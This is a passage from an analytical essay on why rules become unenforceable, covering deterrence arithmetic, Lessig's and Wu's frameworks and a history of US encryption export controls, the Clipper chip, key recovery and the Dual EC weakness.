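# When rules become unenforceable: what took over in encryption, spam and music file sharing, and what that predicts for AI chips and model weights

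## What makes a rule enforceable, and what can replace it

A rule is unenforceable when the punishment a violator can expect is too small to change what most people do. New technology has made several rules unenforceable. The United States long required a licence to export strong encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, but the software spread abroad anyway. Legislatures passed laws against spam, but spammers kept sending it. Tens of millions of people copied recorded songs from strangers over the internet, although copyright law prohibited it.

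When a rule fails in this way, something else sometimes partly replaces it. People may disapprove of the act and refrain from it, engineers may build a barrier, governments may pressure the firms that everyone has to use, or a company may sell a lawful alternative that people prefer. Sometimes nothing replaces the rule. The same outcomes are possible in artificial intelligence, where the US government restricts exports of the most capable chips, and officials and some companies have tried to stop the spread of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

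### The expected penalty

Economists explain compliance with a short inequality. Somebody tempted to break a rule compares the gain, b, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance p of having to pay it. Violation pays when

b > p × F

If only one violator in a hundred has to pay a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $50 per violator. That deters someone who stands to gain $30 but not someone who stands to gain $80.

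Limited staff can make a rule collapse suddenly, rather than weaken gradually as p falls, as this account would otherwise predict. Suppose an agency can punish K violators a year and picks them at random from a larger number, N. Then p = K/N, and violation pays once N exceeds K × F / b. If K is 100, the fine F is $5,000 and the gain b is $50, the threshold is 10,000 violators. At 9,000, each violator faces an expected penalty of about $56, more than the $50 gain, so some give up, and each one who does raises the risk for the rest. At 20,000, with the same fine and staff, the expected penalty is $25, and every new violator lowers it further.

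The idea comes from Mark Kleiman, a scholar of drug policy and crime control, who later called it enforcement swamping. Kleiman (1991), in *Modelling Drug Markets*, worked it out for 1,000 commuters who choose each morning between a private car park at $6 and free spaces meant for shoppers. A parking ticket costs $10, and the town's one ticket-writer can issue 100 a day. If all the commuters park illegally, each pays an average of $1 a day in fines, so they carry on. If only a handful do, each gets a ticket every day and soon returns to the private car park. The tipping point is 167 violators, when the average fine is about $6. Illegal parking is cheaper than the car park above that number and more expensive below it, so two towns with the same fines, prices and staff can settle into opposite habits. Kleiman concluded that an orderly population may be no more conscientious than a disorderly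 one and may only have had a luckier history.

Restoring compliance takes much more enforcement than maintaining it. Near the tipping point, a half-time assistant is enough, because 150 tickets spread over 167 cars bring the expected penalty to about $9. The town can let the assistant go once the number of violators has fallen below 100. If everyone is already parking illegally, the town needs more than 600 tickets a day, which is the work of over six people. Kleiman's cheaper remedy was to concentrate enforcement on one row of spaces at a time. The single ticket-writer covers one row until nobody parks there, then adds the next, since an empty row needs no tickets. Timing matters for the same reason. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) found that the same resources achieve more before an illicit market has grown than after.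 This is a problem for regulators of software, because software can gain millions of users before an agency has finished hiring.

In the arithmetic above, deterring a million violators by raising the fine would take a fine of more than $500,000, which few people could pay. Heavier punishment also seems to deter less than the formula implies. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, argued that many offenders are impulsive and short-sighted, so quick and predictable punishment deters them better than rare and heavy punishment. And where the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, adding officers will not help.

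Kleiman acknowledged that the model is a limiting case. Police make more arrests in a busy market than in a quiet one, and politicians send police to places with more trouble, so K tends to rise with N. Swamping still occurs as long as K rises more slowly than N. Kleiman thought the model fit best where court time and prison space, rather than police hours, limited enforcement.

A more serious difficulty is that the example assumes commuters have no conscience. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) argues against a pure penalty model on the grounds that people respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one, and that other ways of securing compliance are at least as powerful and cost less. If Tyler is right, people can keep following a rule even when the expected penalty is too small to deter them. The inequality then shows when punishment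 no longer supports a rule, but not that people will break it.

### Hidden, out of reach, or too many

Even when the agency has time to pursue a violator, it often cannot find and charge them, which we have ignored so far. Let s be the share of violators whom the agency can identify and bring before a court. The chance of punishment is then the smaller of s and K/N, and technology can lower it in three ways.

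Technology can hide the act, as a radar detector does for a speeding driver and encryption does for the contents of a message. It can move the actor, as when casinos put their servers abroad because gambling laws stop at the border. Or it can multiply the actors, by letting anyone do at home what once took a factory or a printing press. Hiding the act or moving the actor reduces s, while multiplying the actors raises N.

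The distinction affects which remedies can work. With a fine of $5,000 and a gain of $50, violation pays whenever s is below 1 percent, and new staff make no difference because they have nobody to charge. If the only problem is too many violators for the existing staff, hiring more or using Kleiman's row-by-row method can in principle restore enforcement. Early writers on internet law tended to focus on s. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, described a widespread belief that anonymity and the internet's spread over many jurisdictions had put online behaviour beyond any government's control.

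### Lessig's four constraints

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, thought the belief mistaken, and the reply rests on a scheme that many later writers have borrowed. Law, on this view, is one of four things that constrain what people do:

- Law works through the state's threat of punishment after the act.
- Norms also work through punishment after the act, but a community inflicts it, without any central authority. A norm, as the word is used from here on, is a standard of conduct that people keep out of conscience or for fear of others' disapproval, with no court or agency involved.
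- Markets work through price, which a buyer has to meet beforehand.
- Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have made it, and it works at the moment of the act. Nobody can see through a wall.

The four depend on one another. Lessig's example is the sale of pornography to children. In a shop, the law forbids it, most adults frown on it and the goods cost money, but all of this relies on the shopkeeper being able to see that the customer is a child. The operator of a 1990s website could not see this, so the rule was no longer workable there, even though the law and parents' views had not changed.

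Online, the counterpart of architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do. Because people can change code, Lessig concluded that a government can make the internet easier to regulate by influencing its design. Many of the substitutes in the cases that follow are technical controls, which are features of software, hardware or a network that make an act impossible, harder, or easier to detect.

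Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepted most of this but objected to the comparison with buildings. Software does resemble a wall in that it works without further human attention and prevents an act instead of punishing it. But a programmer can make a rule as intricate as they like, far beyond what an architect can build into a wall. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual drinks machine that gives its whole stock to a customer who pays with a dime during one particular five-minute period each month and then quickly presses "cola" three times.

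Two of the consequences bear on whether software can replace a failed law. First, users cannot ignore a software rule the way neighbours ignore much of the law when they prefer to settle matters among themselves. Second, software is prone to sudden and complete failure. One wrong character can open a security hole, and attackers can use software to repeat a successful attack on millions of machines. This is worse than swamping, because a swamped agency still punishes its hundred violators a year, while a broken software lock may stop nobody. Partly for this reason, Grimmelmann expected software to do well at running online markets and badly at restricting the copying of digital media.

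### Changing a law and designing around it

Lessig's scheme mostly covers what regulators can do. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu (2003) examined how those being regulated respond. He argued that a group burdened by a law can either try to change it, through lobbying or litigation, or avoid it.

Wu compares the two with an example about speeding. A driver gains $50 from doing 80 miles an hour where the limit is 55. The fine is $500 and the chance of a ticket is 20 percent, so the expected penalty is $100 and the driver keeps to the limit. If a perfect radar detector then goes on sale for $40, the expected penalty drops to zero and the driver comes out $10 ahead by speeding. The law no longer deters the driver, even though the fine and the policing haven't changed. Wu concludes that when avoidance is fully effective, compliance depends on the price of avoidance and hardly at all on the punishment.

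Repeal would be cheaper still. If a lobbying campaign costs $100,000 and there are 100,000 drivers, each would pay $1 for a benefit of $50. This seldom happens, because drivers gain from repeal whether or not they contribute, so each waits for the others to pay. A radar detector, by contrast, benefits the person who buys it. Organised groups therefore tend to change laws, while large unorganised ones tend to avoid them, usually with a tool that someone else built and sold or gave away. Wu's main example is Napster and the file-sharing programs that followed it, which amounted to a temporary repeal of copyright for people who knew how to use them.

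Avoidance takes two forms. The cruder is evasion, which means breaking the law while lowering the odds of punishment, as a bank robber does by wearing a mask. The subtler is "avoision", a word Wu borrows from the legal scholar Leo Katz. It means exploiting the gap between a law's purpose and what it covers, as a tax lawyer does. Wu thinks programmers who design around a law work in much the same way.

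*Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (Wu, 2017) describes a shift from evasion to mimicry among internet businesses. Those of the late 1990s and early 2000s relied on concealment or geography to evade the law. The more successful businesses that followed shape a regulated activity so that it looks like an unregulated one. Wu does not regard all of this as abuse, since somebody has to challenge an outdated law before anyone will reconsider it. But Wu also wants officials to keep enforcing most old laws, because a prosecution forces the public to decide whether it still cares about the purpose behind them.

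Wu argued that most laws survive because avoidance by design works only against laws with particular weaknesses. Copyright relied on a small number of firms to make everyone else comply, and the public felt little guilt about copying at home. It also matters who loses from the avoidance. Record companies had a great deal to lose and were organised, so they responded with lawsuits, lobbying and technical countermeasures. When shoppers used mail-order and online catalogues to escape state sales taxes, the losers were taxpayers in general, who did very little. Someone usually has to pay for a substitute when a rule becomes unenforceable, so a rule whose beneficiaries are scattered is less likely to get one.

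### Intermediaries and chokepoints

Copyright relied on intermediaries, a common kind of firm that others must go through in order to act, such as an internet provider, a bank or a file host. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper regime" for making such parties liable for what they let through. Doctors are the standard example, because patients cannot easily abuse prescription drugs if doctors decline to prescribe them.

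A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers or intermediaries that a rule aimed at them reaches almost everyone. The swamping model explains its appeal to enforcers. If 20,000 violators all depend on 40 suppliers, an agency that can bring 100 cases a year can pursue every supplier but only a tiny fraction of the violators. Suppliers also have addresses and assets, so they are easier to find and penalise. As Wu observed, a chokepoint works only while the service remains specialised. Once ordinary people can do the intermediary's work themselves, the agency has to pursue the violators directly again. Even then, people may keep using the intermediary for its convenience and trustworthiness, sometimes for years after a determined person could have avoided it.

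A rule can still work when some people get past it. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Jack Goldsmith and Wu argued that a law does not need perfect enforcement online, so long as it makes the forbidden thing more expensive or more troublesome for most people. Kleiman had earlier judged drug enforcement by how much demand falls as price and trouble rise. He granted that critics were strictly right that anyone who really wants drugs can get them, but thought this beside the point. A prohibition acts somewhat like a tax, because illegal sellers cannot advertise, borrow from banks or sue a partner who cheats them, and their customers spend time searching and bear risks of their own.

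Small obstacles can have large effects. According to Kleiman, heroin of a given purity cost about twice as much in Central Harlem as on the Lower East Side for more than a decade, yet Harlem buyers kept buying near home rather than travel less than an hour by subway. Agencies can also create some obstacles without using their scarce capacity to punish. Kleiman mentions changing traffic patterns around drug markets and sending postcards to the owners of cars seen cruising there, neither of which requires a trial.

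The reply is strongest for goods that people use up, because the buyer, such as a heroin user, has to keep finding a seller. It is weaker for anything that can be copied for free, because a single success may supply everyone else. Even very low leakage, the share of forbidden acts that still succeed under a given control, can then be too much.

### How to tell what took over

Norms have taken over from a failed law if most people keep to the old rule although the expected penalty has fallen below what they would gain by breaking it, and if breaking it is still so easy and cheap that no barrier, intermediary or better product explains their restraint. There should also be some sign of the norm at work, such as guilt, or a loss of standing among people whose opinion the violator values. People often skip this test and credit norms with whatever good behaviour remains. Surveys of opinion are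 weak evidence. In one that Wu cites, 14 percent of respondents called illegal copying of software a serious crime, and 30 percent said the same of driving at 40 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, but these figures don't show how many of them copied software or how fast they drove. A norm also needs a community, as Grimmelmann remarks, and apart from conscience, it works through disapproval, which requires somebody to notice the act.

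The test of a technical control is whether the act becomes rare where the control operates and returns where someone has removed or defeated it, without a steady flow of punishments to explain the difference. A control can still pass this test if a statute obliges manufacturers to install it, because the law then acts on a few manufacturers while the control restrains everyone else. If the thing being controlled can be copied freely, the control must stop most attempts and also keep the people who succeed from supplying everyone else.

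If pressure on intermediaries replaced the rule, the forbidden act should decline when particular firms withdraw their services, and what remains should move to routes that bypass those firms. If a lawful product replaced the rule, people will have left the forbidden source while they could still use it. If the act continues at its old volume, or declines only because people have lost interest, nothing replaced the rule. Several substitutes can operate at once. The best evidence then comes from timing and from places that had one substitute but not another.

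## Encryption export controls, 1976 to 2000

The key to an encrypted message is a number, and engineers measure its length in binary digits, or bits. Length matters because an eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) 56-bit keys, which is 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many.

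Lengthening a key adds far more work for an attacker than for the person who holds the key. An ordinary computer can use a 128-bit key almost as easily as a 40-bit one, but a machine fast enough to try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. The US government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it limited the strength of the encryption that Americans could export. Large software companies kept to the limit until the government dropped most of it in January 2000. Free programs spread abroad despite the limit, and foreign companies wrote their own encryption software.

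### How governments lost their monopoly

For much of the twentieth century, governments and armies had advanced encryption almost to themselves. They guarded the methods closely. Encryption was also hard for others to use because sender and recipient needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely beforehand. An embassy could send the key by courier, but this was impractical for a shop with many customers.

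*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) dates the change to 1976, when the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method they called public-key cryptography. Each person has two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so two people who have never met can write to each other in secret. The paper was public, so programmers in any country could build on it.

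The government was meanwhile looking for a cipher for its own unclassified data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM had developed a cipher with a 128-bit key by 1971 and reportedly cut the key to 56 bits after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The shortened version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). One critic suspected that the agency did not want manufacturers selling a cipher worldwide that it could not break.

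### Licences and key lengths

The State Department put encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and military radar, so exporters needed a licence. The NSA advised on applications. Officials generally let companies export products with 40-bit keys and refused most applications for anything longer, although they made exceptions for banks and for foreign subsidiaries of US companies. Officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could already buy the same thing elsewhere.

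"Export" included posting an encryption program on the internet where a foreigner could download it, and disclosing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Americans could still use any encryption they liked at home and send encrypted messages abroad, but they could not export the tools for making and reading them.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and the government then loosened the limits in stages. At first it used the longer keys as a bargaining chip for key recovery, an arrangement that lets the authorities obtain a spare key. Leaving aside the special treatment of banks and some other customers, these were the main steps:

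| Period | What a US company could export to an ordinary foreign customer |
|---|---|
| Until late 1996 | 40-bit keys |
| From late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery built in |
| From 1998 | 56-bit keys after a one-time government review, with no promise about key recovery |
| From January 2000 | Any length after a one-time review |

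The exceptions grew so complicated that Denning and Baugh (1999) needed a large grid of customer and product types for their September 1999 guide to the regulations. For example, a bank in an approved country could receive encryption of any strength, but only for its own business and for dealings with its customers, who could not use it to write to one another.

### Breaking the permitted keys

By the mid-1990s outsiders could break the 40-bit keys that the government allowed. A researcher named Doligez found one in eight days with 112 workstations. Netscape, then the leading browser company, had estimated that decrypting a single internet session would take at least $10,000 worth of computing time. In January 1996 an MIT student named Twyman found another key with one briefcase-sized graphics computer (*Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, 1996). The machine tested about 830,000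 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every possible key.

A year later the security company RSA offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy*, reported breaking the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, had linked 250 idle workstations that together tested 100 billion keys an hour, according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. The prize was $1,000, and the attack probably cost very little because the machines were idle anyway.

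At Goldberg's speed, searching every 56-bit key would have taken about 82 years. Volunteers known as the Bovine group divided the work among many computers and found a key about nine months after the contest opened. The New York Times (1997) observed that the software industry could now argue that even 56 bits were too few. At that point, the government let companies export 56-bit encryption only if they had agreed to develop key recovery.

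How much this mattered depended on who was attacking. A thief who wanted one credit card number would not organize a network of volunteers for nine months. A bank or an exporter worried about a foreign intelligence service had more reason to want longer keys. The contests made the export rule less attractive to obey, but no harder to enforce. They raised the gain from breaking the rule (b in the penalty inequality) and gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American products.

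### PGP and the limits of prosecution

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that made strong encryption available to ordinary computer users. People uploaded it only to sites in the United States, but foreign internet users soon had it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations and brought no charges.

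Hiring more investigators would not have helped in the PGP case. The government knew who had written the program, but it would have had to prove that this person had exported it. Users who downloaded a copy abroad were hard to identify and mostly out of reach of an American court. A conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad, and one copy was enough to supply everyone there.

The investigation may still have frightened other people. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, said in a court declaration that fear of violating the regulations had led to self-censorship. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in 1994 that the government benefited from keeping the boundary vague because people who had every right to export held back. This fits Tyler's point that deterrence depends on the risk people perceive. Identifiable academics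 with employers had more to lose than people copying files anonymously.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the Commerce Department's annual defence of the controls, conceded that the department had trouble detecting some transfers because software travels over the internet and encryption is often only one part of a larger product. It added that valuable sales leave a commercial trail, and that the department could police proprietary software more easily than "open source" software, whose code anyone may read and copy.

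### Printed code and the courts

The controls also treated source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, in a way that was awkward to defend. It could be exported freely on paper but not on disk. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that it did not control the book, but it then ruled that a diskette containing the same code was a "defense article". Anyone abroad who had the book could type in the code or scan it. The Commerce Department later reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which left publishers unsure whether they could export their books.

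Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials classified as a munition. He also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the government was controlling the diskette because of what it would help foreigners do, not because of any ideas it contained. Karn had argued that the same algorithms were already widely available abroad, but Richey treated that as a foreign policy dispute in which the court would not intervene. After control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, the case returned to the district court, which ordered a hearing on whether the diskette was materially different from the printed page for someone who wanted a working encryption system.

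Daniel Bernstein had more success for a time. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to publish it. The department said he needed a licence for the academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English, although it later exempted the paper. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges on the Ninth Circuit held that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. They found that the licensing system was a "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They held it unconstitutional because officials could refuse almost at will, an application referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The dissenting judge argued that the great majority of people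 use encryption code to protect their messages and not to express anything.

The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the ruling on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would relax the controls. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that the new regulations permitted posting the code online. The suit continued until 2003, when the district judge ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

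Junger, who wanted to post encryption programs on a course website, won a more durable precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and people now cite that holding in arguments over whether model weights are speech. But the court added that national security can outweigh the protection, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the amended regulations.

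No appeals court ruling striking down the controls was therefore in force when the government relaxed them. The lawsuits may still have led the government to act sooner. It transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department just before the district court ruled in Bernstein's favour in December 1996, and it issued the new regulations before the Ninth Circuit could rehear the appeal. But industry and Congress were pressing for the same changes in those years, so the timing is only weak evidence that the lawsuits had an effect.

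### Foreign products and American market share

Export controls on American encryption achieved less if foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. The fullest count of foreign products is in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, published in June 1999. They updated a database that the security company Trusted Information Systems had maintained since 1993. To find new products, they posted requests for information on cryptography newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They identified 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

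At least 167 of the 805 foreign products, about one in five, used an algorithm that the researchers classed as strong, such as Triple DES or the Swiss-developed IDEA, which has a 128-bit key. The researchers judged that foreign products were, on average, comparable in quality to American ones.

Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied for industry on encryption policy, paid for part of the research, and two of the five researchers worked for a security software company. These ties are a reason for some caution about the judgement of quality, but less so about the list, which the researchers printed in an appendix for others to check. More importantly, the list does not show how many people used the products. Some of the increase since 1997 may also reflect a more thorough search. The 1997 edition had listed 963 American products against the 656 foreign ones, so the United States was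 still the largest producer even by this measure.

The Commerce Department and the NSA had studied the market in 1996. According to Hoffman and colleagues, they found that US software still dominated world markets, and that American encryption remained the leading choice where strong encryption was not available. They also conceded to critics that customers could not tell how strong a product was, so a foreign one labelled "DES" might win a sale even if it was less secure than its maker claimed. They conceded too that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software. The NSA was not a neutral party, because its work depended on weak foreign encryption.

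The two studies are compatible. By the late 1990s, anyone abroad could find strong encryption if they looked for it, but most computer users there ran American software and used whatever encryption came with it. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly told Congress that criminals and hostile governments had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in the mass-market products they used.

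Some customers did switch to foreign suppliers. A government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat, a four-year-old German company, had taken half of the European internet banking market. Brokat had started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software too.

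### The January 2000 rule

American software companies could not quietly evade the rule as PGP's users did, because they were large and well known and their sales left records. They were also organised, and in Wu's account organised groups are more likely to change a law than to avoid it. They lobbied alongside privacy groups, and 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The institute had taken a side in the dispute by joining a brief in Bernstein's case alongside civil liberties groups.

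Congress never passed the bill. The Clinton administration, which had opposed it, conceded most of its substance anyway, first in an announcement in September 1999 and then in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January. After a one-time technical review, companies could now export encryption with keys of any length to any foreign customer except a government. They could also sell "retail" products to governments, meaning products that were widely available and needed little support from the seller. Programmers who published source code without charging a royalty did not need the review. They only had to e-mail the bureau a copy or the web address, and posting the code where anyone could download it no longer counted as knowingly making a forbidden export.

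The government kept several controls:

- It continued to bar exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.
- Companies needed a licence to sell specialised products to foreign governments, or to an internet provider that would use them to serve a government. In October 2000 the bureau dropped this requirement for the European Union and eight other countries, except for code-breaking tools.
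- For many other products, the seller still had to submit the design for review and report sales afterwards.

The bureau denied very few applications under the licensing system that remained. In fiscal year 2000 it processed 1,094 applications and denied nine, worth about $3 million in total. It approved 842, worth $1.9 billion, and returned the rest without a decision. Companies may have chosen not to apply where they expected a denial.

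### Did the controls fail?

Critics said at the time that the controls had failed, and the Economic Strategy Institute called them "indefensible". The critics were largely right if the purpose was to keep strong encryption away from terrorists, criminals and hostile states. Those groups had the most reason to seek it out, and by 1999 they could choose from PGP, at least 167 foreign products and the printed code.

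In the *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the Commerce Secretary certified that the controls worked. His argument was mainly that a small group of leading companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and so formed a chokepoint. But the export statute called for such a finding, and the report contained no measurements to support it. A presidential order had also excused officials from considering whether similar products were available abroad, partly because the facts were classified.

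A better case for the controls is that they delayed the spread of strong cryptography abroad. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that the spread of cryptographic products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States. The judges described the government's interest as "halting or slowing" that spread. The law professor Michael Froomkin wrote in 1996 that a major goal of policy for two decades had been to stop strong mass-market cryptography from becoming widely available abroad. Kehl and colleagues, who opposed the controls, also describe delay as a reason for keeping them. Officials seldom said this so plainly in public and talked mostly about terrorists and drug smugglers.

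The controls partly achieved that aim. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often could not get licences to export strong encryption, so they made separate foreign versions of their products with weak encryption or none. Many smaller companies could not afford two versions and sold the weak one to Americans as well. This helps an intelligence agency a good deal even if a determined spy can download PGP, because most people never change their software's default settings.

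The length of the delay is hard to establish. Few members of the public needed encryption before commerce moved onto the internet in the mid-1990s, and the limits were mostly gone by early 2000, which suggests a delay of a few years for browsers and office software. The delay does not include the years until September 2014, when Apple and then Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, because American companies had by then been free to sell strong encryption almost everywhere for over fourteen years. Kehl and colleagues link the 2014 change to Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in 2013, which damaged customers' trust in American technology companies.

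The weak export versions also caused harm long after the rule ended. In March 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack in which an eavesdropper tricks a browser and a website into using the old export-grade keys. Engineers had stopped using these keys after 2000 but left the option in their software. They were 512-bit keys for RSA, a public-key system that needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers do for the same protection. By 2015 an attacker could break one in hours. The flaw exposed traffic from Apple and Android devices to hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. Researchers found a similar weakness, Logjam, two months later.

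## What governments tried in place of encryption controls, 1993 to 2026

The export limits applied to products that left the country, so they did not cover a telephone call between two Americans. The FBI wanted to be able to listen to some of those calls. In a classified 1992 report, quoted at length in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the bureau asked for encryption that outsiders could not break but police could decrypt in real time. It also wanted to ban any encryption that did not meet this standard.

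The Clinton administration offered strong encryption with a spare key held by officials, rather than banning strong encryption. Few people wanted it. Investigators and intelligence agencies then found other ways to read messages, and by 2026 several governments were trying to make large technology companies keep their customers' data readable.

### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Government engineers had designed it to go inside telephones, with later versions planned for computers. The arrangement was called key escrow, because a third party held a copy of the key, much as a lawyer holds a deposit. It was meant to work as follows:

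1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own. Officials split a copy of that key into two pieces, neither of any use alone, and gave one to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to one in the Treasury.
2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key for that conversation.
3. Each chip then sent a short block of data down the line. It contained the key for the call, locked with the chip's permanent key, together with the serial number.
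4. Police who had a court order and had tapped the line read the serial number and asked the two agencies for their pieces. With the pieces joined, they could unlock the key for the call and listen.

Everyone else faced a key with about a trillion times as many possible values as the 40-bit keys then allowed for export. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer at the time, told Jarvis and Martin that Vice President Al Gore admired the plan because every other option meant an unsatisfying compromise.

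Privacy groups did not trust the government to stay within the court-order rule. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that voters occasionally elect very bad people, who would inherit the ability to watch every opponent. Cryptographers disliked having to rely on a cipher that the NSA kept secret. Manufacturers doubted that anybody abroad would buy a telephone if two Washington agencies held its keys.

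Clipper was also voluntary. It put enforcement into the hardware, like the location checks that American legislators later proposed for AI chips. But buyers could choose a telephone without it, and the people the FBI most wanted to listen to had the strongest reason to choose one.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that people could use the chip and still keep the police from listening in. The receiving chip checked the block of data only with a short checksum, a number that shows whether data has arrived intact. A computer could find a meaningless block that passed the check by trial and error, and the call would then go through with full-strength encryption and no key the police could recover. The method was too slow for ordinary telephone calls, but it embarrassed the government, which had asked the public to trust its engineering. AT&T had built the chip into a telephone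 attachment, and the Justice Department was the only large buyer.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow". Jarvis and Martin disagree, pointing out that the administration was still promoting key escrow in 1997 and that none of their interviewees named Blaze's work as decisive. Both accounts can be right, since Kehl and colleagues are describing the chip and Jarvis and Martin are describing the wider policy, which lasted longer.

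### Stronger exports in return for spare keys

In July 1996 the White House proposed that trusted private companies, rather than federal agencies, hold the spare keys. It now called this "key recovery" and promoted it as a convenience for customers who lost their own keys. In October it offered to allow exports of 56-bit encryption in return for a promise of key recovery.

The terms gave companies a reason to keep their promise. Export licences lasted six months, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. After two years, the limit for products without key recovery was to fall back to 40 bits. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed a "key-recovery alliance" that month, and membership later passed fifty. An official in Gore's office thought this was a critical mass.

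It is unclear how many of the companies meant to deliver. Jim Bidzos, the head of the encryption company RSA, belonged to the alliance, but in September 1997 he wrote in the New York Times that the proposal was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later recalled that some members wanted to help and others just did not want to refuse. Promising to develop something later took little effort, and the companies got permission to export at once. The government dropped the condition in 1998.

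To find out why the policy failed, Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people who had been involved for interviews, and eleven agreed. Most of the eleven mainly credited industry. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said that officials heard the privacy arguments but found the commercial ones easier to accept. By late 1997, he recalled, the general feeling was that it was too late to contain encryption and there was little sense in holding back American companies.

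PGP played little part in these discussions because it was too hard for most people to use. The court cases did not come up in the policy papers McConnell saw. Only Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, clearly disagreed. He thought the court rulings and public anger over privacy had ended the policy, and he had not seen industry as a big influence.

Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier are not strong evidence, and several of them had reputations to protect. But the timing supports the majority's account. Key recovery could work in a world market only if other governments joined in, and in 1997 they declined. In May, the OECD, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, did not endorse it. In October, the European Commission rejected it, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

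Baker still doubted the commercial argument. For example, a company could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with Turkish authorities, under Turkish court orders. He said that nobody examined such options closely, because companies did not want them and no one would rely on the NSA for market research.

### Weak standards and leftover ciphers

The NSA also had ways to attack encryption that did not need the public's consent. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, gave journalists documents about a programme called BULLRUN, which aimed to defeat widely used encryption. Its methods included influencing international standards and inserting weaknesses into commercial products. A British document from 2010 described a decade of such work, so it would have begun at about the time the export limits ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have turned to covert access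 because it had lost the public argument. The timing is consistent with this, but no published document gives that as the reason.

The best-known example is Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. It relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a curve. P = e × Q, where e is a number that nobody can feasibly work out from the points. But whoever picked the constants could have chosen e first and kept it. With e and a few dozen bytes of the generator's output, that person could calculate its internal state and predict all later output, including the numbers used to make other people's keys.

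Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, but did not publish them. By then Microsoft and the free OpenSSL library offered Dual EC as an option, and one of RSA's products used it by default.

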